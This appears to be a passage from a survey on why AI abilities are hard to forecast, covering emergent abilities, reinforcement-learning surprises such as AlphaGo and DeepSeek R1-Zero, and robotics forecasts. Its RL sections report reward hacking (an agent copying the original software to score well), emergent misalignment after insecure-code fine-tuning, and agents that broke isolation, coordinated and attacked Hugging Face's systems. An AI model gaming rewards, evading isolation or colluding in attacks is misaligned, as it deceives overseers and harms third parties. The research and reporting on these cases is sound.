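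An experiment on MMLU shows how this can work with two skills. To score well, a model must know the subject and answer in the required multiple-choice format. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and reset part of its final layers to random values. They then trained it again on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times with different random values. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. These models had not learned the answer format, so their scores could not reflect anything they knew about the subjects. When the share was above 20%, all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or higher.

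Better measurement can help here if someone knows what the component skills are and tests each one separately. This is easy for MMLU, because a tester can check whether the model names one of the options. But people may not know which skills a task requires if no model can do it yet.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenge the mirage argument more strongly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions. When they plotted scores against loss, the three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained long enough to reach a given loss did as well as a larger model that reached it sooner.

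On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were exam questions and school maths problems, each in English and Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold was about the same for all four sets, even though they differ in format and language.

Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring was responsible. For the exam questions, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, which can change by any amount, and the improvement still began at the threshold. The Brier score also changed at that point. It had been improving before then, but they warn that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. Snell and colleagues also found a jump on MMLU under a probability-based score, and another on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday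 reasoning questions.

They also trained 28 smaller models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text. These scored close to chance on all four of the difficult tasks. Someone who had only those models could have predicted a larger model's loss quite well, but would have had no sign of the threshold at which its exam scores would start to rise. A developer also cannot assume that the threshold of 2.2 applies to another model, since the loss depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens.

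### Luck in training

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the training text. Developers usually train only one model at each large size, so they can't tell how much of its performance is due to the seed. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

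At many sizes, models trained on the same data with the same settings fell into two groups, with some handling the longer numbers well and others mostly failing. In a similar counting task, performance improved smoothly with size for one seed and jumped suddenly for another. As models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A developer who trained one model at each size would probably see only the switch.

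Zhao and colleagues also scored each model by its largest loss on any token of an answer, which removes the all-or-nothing effect. The models still fell into two groups. In the MMLU experiment, when questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 half-billion-parameter models also split into two groups, one scoring close to zero and the other at or above the level of guessing. This split also remained when the researchers measured loss. With the same mixture, a model three times as large reached at least about the level of guessing every time.

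Models below a minimum size failed with every random seed. Those with a single layer never handled numbers longer than the ones they had trained on, however wide the researchers made them, though they were perfect on the lengths they had seen. Above the minimum, success became possible and then gradually more likely as models grew. Most seeds succeeded only at sizes well above the minimum, so the size at which an ability first appears in published results may be a poor guide to the size it requires.

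Measuring many seeds lets forecasters treat an apparent jump as a probability of success, but it can't settle whether the next model will succeed, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times. It is also unclear how far the results apply to frontier models, because Zhao and colleagues worked with small networks and partly reset ones, and the differences in their experiments shrank as the models grew.

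### Learning that comes late

A model can memorise its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. Power and colleagues, whose work Du and colleagues summarise, found this in networks trained on small sets of algorithmic problems. The networks fitted their training examples while still doing no better than chance on new problems, but after much more training they answered the new problems perfectly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

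The training loss gives forecasters little warning of the change, because the network already fits the training examples and the loss has hardly any room to fall. Scores on new problems show the change once it happens, but they are also flat until then.

It's not clear how much grokking matters for large language models. Power and colleagues saw it in models that fit their training data closely, but large language models are generally trained on too much text to fit all of it that well. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might fit some patterns, such as numerical addition, while it is still far from fitting the rest. This would connect grokking to sudden abilities, but they did not test it.

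### New data and methods

A scaling curve describes what happens when a developer makes a model larger and changes nothing else, but developers often change the data, the architecture and the training method too. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored close to chance. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on all of them. Wei and colleagues thought the reason might be that PaLM's training data had more code and more languages, or that PaLM splits numbers into digits. Nobody ran the experiments because testing every difference would have cost too much.

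Training models to follow instructions is an even clearer case. In the first experiments, it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 68 billion or more. Soon afterwards, other researchers produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, so the technique didn't need as large a model as the first results might have suggested. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning from human ratings, and people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of much larger models.

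Even with more precise scores, a forecaster could not have predicted any of this without knowing what researchers were going to invent, or at least allowing for the possibility that a method would suddenly start working on smaller models.

### Attempts to predict the jumps

Snell and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict a jump before it happens, using models that are still guessing at a task to predict when larger ones will succeed. They fine-tuned the small models, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models also stay near guessing until they are strong enough to improve, but the improvement starts at a higher loss, so it appears in weaker models. With more examples, it appears in even weaker ones.

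The researchers described the score of a model with loss L as

Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement starts, and A sets how fast the score rises after that. They then fitted a second formula for how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants. To predict the ordinary model, which sees only a few examples in its input, they set D to that small number and read off E.

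They tested this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and the GSM8K maths problems, using models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one on all four. In some cases the prediction worked using models trained with only a quarter of the computing power needed to reach the threshold.

This is a real advance, but it gives only a short warning. The largest GPT-3 model used about 13 times as much computing power as the second largest, so a method that works only up to a factor of four ahead would not have covered the gap. An error of 0.1 is also larger than it seems, because if the loss is about 2 and follows Kaplan and colleagues' law for computing power, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to nearly three times as much computing power. The researchers chose benchmarks on which larger models had already succeeded, which let them check their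 answers but means that the main results are predictions about the past. The method also requires examples for fine-tuning, which nobody can collect for a task they haven't thought of.

Most other forecasters rely on a downstream scaling law, a formula that predicts the score on a task from the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often such formulas hold, using 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found scores to be predictable when averaged over many tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, larger models sometimes got worse, improved and then declined, or showed no trend. Some tasks had sudden breakthroughs, and some had results too noisy to extrapolate from.

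The trends also depended on details that seem unimportant. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure their loss on a common sample. When Lourie, Hu and Cho changed this sample from web pages to computer code, the training text that had looked better for one task looked worse. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found different trends for three. For one of these, BoolQ, a trend seemed to be missing from one study only because its models had losses that were too similar. They note that their figures come from just two projects, and that better techniques might make the laws more reliable.

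One such improvement is to tune small models properly. Developers have to choose settings called hyperparameters before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a scaling law. With 64 they could see one, but they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best possible result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

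So some of the unpredictability that earlier researchers reported was probably bad tuning, which developers can fix. But even with well-tuned models, the researchers found that small errors compound when someone extends a curve far beyond the data. Their result also concerns loss, and they did not claim to predict particular skills. For those, they rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same text. A developer could use this to pick the design with the lower loss from a pair, without knowing what either would be able to do.

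All of these methods start from a task already chosen. Listing every ability a model might develop is a separate problem, and Nolfi argues that the list is limited for language models. People wrote the text, so the abilities needed to predict it should be ones that people have, although a model may become better at them than any person. He also thinks text is easier to predict than a robot's movements, where a small difference at the start can have large effects later. The limit he proposes is a hypothesis, and it can't be used to predict when an ability will arrive. He does not extend it to systems that learn by trial and error, which can find solutions that no human has thought of.

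## Reinforcement learning: strategies and reasoning its designers did not specify

In reinforcement learning (RL), the designer sets the reward and leaves the behaviour to training. To predict what an RL system will do, the designer would need to know which behaviour earns the most reward, and finding that out is usually the reason for using RL. The designer would also need to find every mistake in the reward and the simulator beforehand, because training reinforces behaviour that exploits a mistake just as it reinforces a clever solution.

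### Move 37

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. According to its maker, Google DeepMind, AlphaGo combined a search program with two neural networks, one that selected moves and one that predicted the winner. The company first trained it on thousands of games between experts. AlphaGo then played thousands of games against versions of itself and used reinforcement learning to learn from its mistakes.

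AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game went against what Go teachers recommend. Fan Hui, a professional player, says in an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have played it, and that AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance of a human choosing it. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reported that AlphaGo's creative moves in that game surprised the expert commentators. AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match 4–1.

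A system trained on human games produced the one-in-10,000 figure, which estimates how likely a person was to play move 37, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it. A Go board has 361 points, so most turns offer many moves that a human would be very unlikely to choose, mostly because they are bad. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both improbable and good. The AlphaGo team's statement after the match, reproduced on the website History of Information, gives the same odds for move 78 in the fourth game, the move that led to Lee's only win.

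DeepMind trained AlphaGo partly through self-play, which rewarded winning rather than resembling an expert. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that AlphaGo would sometimes depart from human play, but not that it would play Move 37. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value in self-play, where chance affected which moves it explored. A second copy trained on the same human games might never have tried moves of that kind.

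The team also wrote that the 4–1 result surprised them. This is fairly weak evidence of what they had expected, because they said so only after winning, when they had nothing to lose by being modest.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment provides better evidence of surprise. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three simulated hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock an object so that the other team could not move it.

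At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The agents earned no points for touching boxes or ramps, yet they developed six strategies, one after another.

| Games played | New strategy |
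|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter |
| About 100 million | Seekers use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter |
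| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build the shelter |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage, and wrote that they were surprised when two more followed. They recorded this expectation only afterwards, but it is specific and does not flatter them. Box-riding appeared about 270 million games after the ramp defence. Someone who stopped training halfway through that period would probably have concluded that the agents would develop no new strategies.

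Agents could ride a box, which the researchers called surfing, because they could push themselves along whether or not they were on the ground. If an agent stood on a box and grabbed it, the box moved too. The researchers had programmed this movement rule themselves, so in principle they could have worked out what it allowed.

The agents exploited other flaws. Some hiders left the arena, shielding themselves with boxes, even though the researchers had set a 10-point penalty for going too far outside. Others took advantage of inaccuracies in the physics engine, the software that calculates how objects move. Such tricks would fail on a real machine, so they are a problem for anyone who trains a robot in simulation, as OpenAI did with a robot hand.

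Researchers watching only a graph of the agents' rewards would have had little warning of any of this. One team's gain was the other's loss, so both could become far more skilful without either team's reward rising. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they had learned to stop the surfing, probably because small teams often lacked the time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These measures revealed the changes, but choosing them requires knowing which objects matter.

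A small trial run would also have been misleading. Each training update used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. When the researchers cut this to 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged, so the agents did not reach even the ramp defence. With less variation between arenas, fewer of the six stages appeared. The researchers ended by predicting that this version of the game would probably produce no strategies beyond the six.

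### Scoring points without doing the task

A badly chosen reward can produce an agent that scores well but fails at the intended task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows a well-known case from about ten years earlier, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. The designers wanted it to race but had rewarded it for collecting targets, so it did very well by the measure used in training.

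Researchers call this reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a case that the Chinese company DeepSeek measured while training a language model. A second model scored how helpful the answers were. As training went on, the score kept rising while the language model's results in programming contests got worse. The language model had learned to produce answers that the scoring model rated highly, so someone looking only at the score would have thought training was going well.

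Developers can predict reward hacking in general much more easily than they can predict a particular hack. DeepSeek expected its models to exploit any learned scoring model, so it used fixed rules to check answers in maths and programming. But even strict tests can have loopholes. OpenAI reports that an agent told to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, submitted a copy and earned a high reward.

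### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason better through RL alone. Developers usually fine-tuned a model on worked solutions before using RL, but DeepSeek skipped this step. It hypothesized that human solutions might limit what the model would explore.

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then gave the model questions in maths, programming and logic whose answers software could check. For each question, training went through four steps:

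1. The model wrote 16 answers. A short instruction told it to reason first and then give its final answer.
2. Software gave each answer one reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning and the final answer between the required markers.
3. It compared each answer's total reward, r, with those of the other 15:

   A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

4. It then adjusted the weights to make answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely, with a limit on how far the model could change at once.

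Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and 4 are correct. Each correct answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its A is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. Like OpenAI's method for predicting GPT-4's programming skill, this training method works only on problems the model sometimes solves.

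DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 updates with 32 questions in each, producing about 5.3 million answers in total. It tested the model on the AIME, a maths contest for American high-school students. Accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem many times and only its most common answer counted.

Some of those problems could have been in V3-Base's training data, which ran to July 2024. DeepSeek filtered the data but acknowledges that its filter could not catch reworded questions. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese contest held after that date, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model built on the same base. Memorisation therefore probably explains little of the gain.

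### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches. An intermediate version was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek wrote that this was an aha moment for the researchers too.

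To measure the change, DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". These words became five to seven times as common during training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a longer answer has room for more of every word.

The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after update 8,000. The increase came close to update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point. The model's habits thus depended partly on a decision by the developers, even though nobody had told it to write "wait".

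The gain in accuracy was not much of a surprise. DeepSeek had obtained promising results with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, and says these gave it the confidence to scale up. OpenAI's o1, which also reasoned at length before answering, had already reached 79.2% on the same AIME problems by December 2024. DeepSeek's designers had asked for written reasoning, in both the instruction and the format reward, but had not specified its content. Their remark about the aha moment suggests that the form the reasoning took surprised them.

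R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer, an unwelcome result of a reward that did not depend on the language. When DeepSeek trained the next model, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the answers easier to read but performance slightly worse.

### Whether RL teaches anything new

*DeepSeek-R1* presents R1-Zero's reasoning as having developed through RL, but an appendix gives reasons to doubt this. The pretraining data for the base model, V3-Base, already included a large amount of written-out reasoning, and some of the web pages in it contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek writes that this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

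*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Across several model families, in maths, programming and visual reasoning, the RL-trained models did better than the base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts was large.

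An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

RL has made the model far more reliable on the first problem, but the model no longer uses the approach that occasionally solved the second.

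The researchers also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning in the RL-trained models' answers. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what RL can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could give it new patterns of reasoning.

With enough attempts, though, a model can get the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 63% chance of getting the correct one at least once in 1,000 attempts. This is less of a problem in programming, where a random guess will almost never pass the tests.

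A base model may also be able to produce a good answer without being able to recognise it. A network that chose moves at the rate it expected of humans would play move 37 about once in 10,000 tries, so the move was arguably already in its repertoire, but AlphaGo needed self-play to learn that the move was good. Similarly, someone with a maths problem wants the right answer the first time, and cannot pick it out of a thousand attempts unless they know how to check it.

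The dispute continued in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite, that RL can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if developers use a curriculum, which means controlling which problems the model trains on at each stage.

If the sceptics are right, RL should be easier to forecast. Before RL, a developer could give the base model thousands of attempts at a problem. RL might make the skill reliable if the model occasionally succeeded, but probably would not if it never did. Developers could have used this test to predict much of R1-Zero's gain in maths. It would be less useful for behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

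### What RL scaling curves can forecast

Developers would also like to know how much better a model will get if they spend more on RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, because this gave more stable results than the power laws used in pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the curve as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

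- R is the pass rate after an amount C of computing power.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the level at which the curve flattens out.
- C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Every 100 updates, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 questions held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted their curves to the measurements taken after about 1,500 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour).

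A would be the most useful number for a developer, since it is the best result that more training could achieve, but it is the hardest to estimate early. Suppose two training runs both start at 20% and have a B of 1. One will level off at 60%, with a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other at 80%, with a midpoint of 15,000.

| GPU-hours | Run that levels off at 60% | Run that levels off at 80% |
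|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 25.2% | 25.5% |
| 3,000 | 29.2% | 30.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 72.2% |

Ordinary measurement noise would easily hide the early difference. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* notes that the curve usually flattens only late in training, with more computing power than most developers ever use. Some researchers therefore use a simpler formula, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time computing power doubles. This formula can't hold forever, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

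Both formulas fit the existing data almost perfectly. When extended to new data, they were highly reliable up to twice the computing power for maths and for the average over all tasks, but less reliable for programming and planning, where RL training was noisier. Developers can therefore predict much less far ahead from an RL curve than OpenAI did for GPT-4, whose loss it predicted from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the model's computing power.

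The curves also assume that the developer changes nothing during training. A curve fitted to R1-Zero's first 8,000 updates could not have predicted the jump when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tested models on the same kind of questions they were trained on, so its curves do not show what happens on other tasks. A pass rate also does not show how the model reached its answers, just as a predicted win rate in hide-and-seek would not reveal that the seekers would win by riding on boxes.

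### Behaviour outside the task

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on others, even without RL. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure code. When people then asked open-ended questions about power, harm or society, the models gave misaligned answers, meaning answers that conflicted with what their developers wanted. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

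*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the work that followed. The effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets round a model's safety training, because the altered models could still refuse directly harmful requests. A developer who tested only for such refusals could easily have missed the change. Other researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. In some cases, a very small addition to the model's weights was enough to cause it.

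Some evidence suggests that developers could predict where emergent misalignment will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it read each test question before fine-tuning. They could use these to predict how aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. But they already knew the effect existed and had questions that revealed it. Before 2025, a developer fine-tuning a model on code would have had little reason to ask it about power.

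A much more serious case occurred in July 2026. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test communicated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI reported that RL had reinforced some related behaviour and that warning signs had appeared from May. It admitted that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

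## Robots that arrived later than their builders forecast

Developers have often underestimated language models, but builders of machines that act in the physical world have usually been too optimistic. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has published dated predictions of his own since 2018.

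### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. Most people would expect the opposite, since they find checkers harder than picking up a cup. Researchers now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

Moravec attributed this to evolution. Sight and movement have been under natural selection for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain are now devoted to them. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it yet. Movement feels easy because the brain does the work unconsciously. An engineer who wants to copy movement therefore has much more machinery to reproduce than one who wants to copy reasoning.

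Many physical tasks that are easy for young children are still hard for robots. Brooks points out that a four-year-old can walk into an unfamiliar house, climb the stairs and open a door with a kind of handle she has never seen before. He knows of no laboratory that has shown a home robot handling a cluttered house with even a single step. GPT-4 did well on a simulated bar exam in 2023, but more than three years later Astra still failed most of its attempts at simulated tabletop tasks.

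But some skills that evolved long ago turned out to be easier for machines than Moravec's argument suggests. Recognising objects is an ancient ability, and neural networks became good at it in the 2010s, which Brooks says was unexpected. Robots can also do backflips now, though he notes that they practise each routine for a particular hard floor. Developers had plenty of data for both skills, from labelled photographs for recognition and from simulators for backflips. The supply of data seems to be a better predictor than evolutionary age of which skills machines learn first. If so, robots could quickly get better at handling objects once somebody finds enough data.

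### Self-driving cars

Company targets for self-driving cars go back more than a decade. Brooks records the more recent ones in this table.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tesla, 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's taxis in Austin still carried a safety monitor in 2025 |
| Ford, 2016: a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | Ford never launched it |
| Tesla, October 2025: 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year | In November, Tesla changed this to doubling a fleet of about 30 |
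| Tesla, 2025: taxis in six more cities by the end of the year | None |
| Waymo, for 2025: service in Austin and Atlanta | Both opened |
| Waymo, for 2026: service in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | All five were open by December |

Waymo, the driverless taxi service owned by Google's parent company, grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 across 15 markets in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By Waymo's own figures, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

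Driverless cars gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, but they had no passenger on board for nearly half of their miles, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Waymo's service is still not what companies were promising in 2017. Brooks says that "self-driving" then meant a car, often one you owned, that needed no human help. Waymo's cars work only in certain areas and can ask remote staff for advice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes asked a human to confirm that it was safe. The requests piled up, and stopped cars blocked intersections. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need help, so outsiders can't tell how close the service is to the original promise.

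Rare situations have caused much of the remaining trouble. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, entered flooded streets and drove into construction zones. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 because of the construction zone incidents. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that it returned to freeways in July. California barred it from freeways on 11 November after three cars entered a closed work zone and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

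After hundreds of millions of miles, and despite a falling crash rate, the company's cars still couldn't reliably recognise a closed lane. An average crash rate poorly predicts how a car will handle one rare situation, just as a language model's average loss poorly predicts whether it will have one rare skill. A larger fleet also encounters more kinds of rare situations. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, although the rate per mile was falling.

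### OpenAI's robot hand

In October 2019, OpenAI showed a five-fingered robot hand turning the faces of a Rubik's cube until it was solved. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) explains that ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The hand had to make those turns without dropping the cube.

OpenAI trained the policy entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning. No simulator reproduces friction and contact exactly, so OpenAI used many slightly different simulated worlds. Training started in a single world, and software widened the range of conditions, such as friction, as the policy improved. OpenAI hoped that a policy that could handle all these variations would also work on the real hand.

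Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy ten times on the real hand. The full test required 43 successful steps, 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. Very few scrambled cubes need that many turns, so they also reported how often the hand got about halfway, which is enough to solve a cube that needs 15 face turns.

| Training | How the system tracked the faces | 15 turns | 26 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
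| Conditions varied by hand, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions widened automatically, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions widened automatically, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A 20% rate is also more impressive than it looks, because finishing all 43 steps that often requires about 96% reliability on each step, if the steps are independent. A video of a successful attempt would not have shown how often the hand failed.

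The gap between simulation and reality is clearer on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions. A policy trained with manually chosen variations averaged 42.5 successes out of a possible 50 in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The best policy trained with automatic widening averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand.

The hardware also kept changing. OpenAI reran an unaltered policy that had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand in earlier work, and it now averaged 4.0, presumably because the team had modified the hand and the simulator in the meantime. Some of the changes to the hand were needed because parts kept breaking, and one made the finger tendons last about five to ten times longer. Replacing a tendon can make a robot policy perform worse, whereas a language model's weights give the same results on a new computer.

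OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research in October 2020, a year after the demonstration. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, gave his reasons in *What could make AI conscious?*, a 2021 podcast interview. He said that when OpenAI started the team, it thought it could get very far with reinforcement learning and data the robots generated themselves. He had since come to believe that pretraining could improve a model about 100 times more cheaply, but robotics had no equivalent of the web's text to pretrain on. Video might eventually fill the gap, he said, but it required far more computing power than text, and the resulting models might be too large to control a robot in real time.

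A company spokesperson emphasised a different reason in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021), saying that other approaches, such as learning from human feedback, led to faster progress in OpenAI's reinforcement learning research. OODA Loop, summarising a 2024 Forbes report, adds that OpenAI had struggled with hardware. These reasons are compatible. Zaremba said that a company devoted to robots would probably have carried on.

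Zaremba also said that if he ran a robotics company, he would hire plenty of people to operate robots, record a million movements and train a model to imitate them. Later robot models such as π0.5 use much the same method, so he seems to have been right about the technique even though OpenAI didn't pursue it at the time.

### Humanoid robots

In January 2025, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company planned to build roughly 10,000 of its Optimus humanoid robots that year. He thought it would probably fall short of that but make several thousand, and he was confident that these would be doing useful things by the end of the year. In January 2026, he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it in any material way.

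The deadlines for other forecasts have not yet passed. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households by 2030. With roughly 130 million households in the country, that would mean about 13 million robots. iRobot's products are in about 55 million homes worldwide, but the company needed more than 20 years to sell them, and a vacuum cleaner is a much simpler machine than a humanoid. Infobae reports that OpenAI, which is developing its own humanoid, hopes to demonstrate it publicly for the first time in 2027.

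Some humanoids have industrial jobs, or at least trials. The Robot Report describes one made by Figure at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Shipment counts don't show how many humanoids are useful, since customers also buy them for research and shows. The builders' own statements are better evidence. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that many leaders of humanoid companies thought the machines were overhyped. The chief technology officer of Agility Robotics said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

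Brooks doubts the forecasts. He says that humanoids that appear autonomous in videos have a remote human operator when people see them in person, and that their batteries last minutes instead of hours. He also points to safety rules, which require an industrial robot to have a red button that cuts power to its motors. A walking humanoid that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button. A lighter robot would be less dangerous, but it could not hold up an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs companies propose for humanoids.

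His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he is not a neutral judge. Some of his claims are also very broad, such as his statement that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. The makers of the robots in factory trials would surely dispute that.

### The 100,000-year data gap

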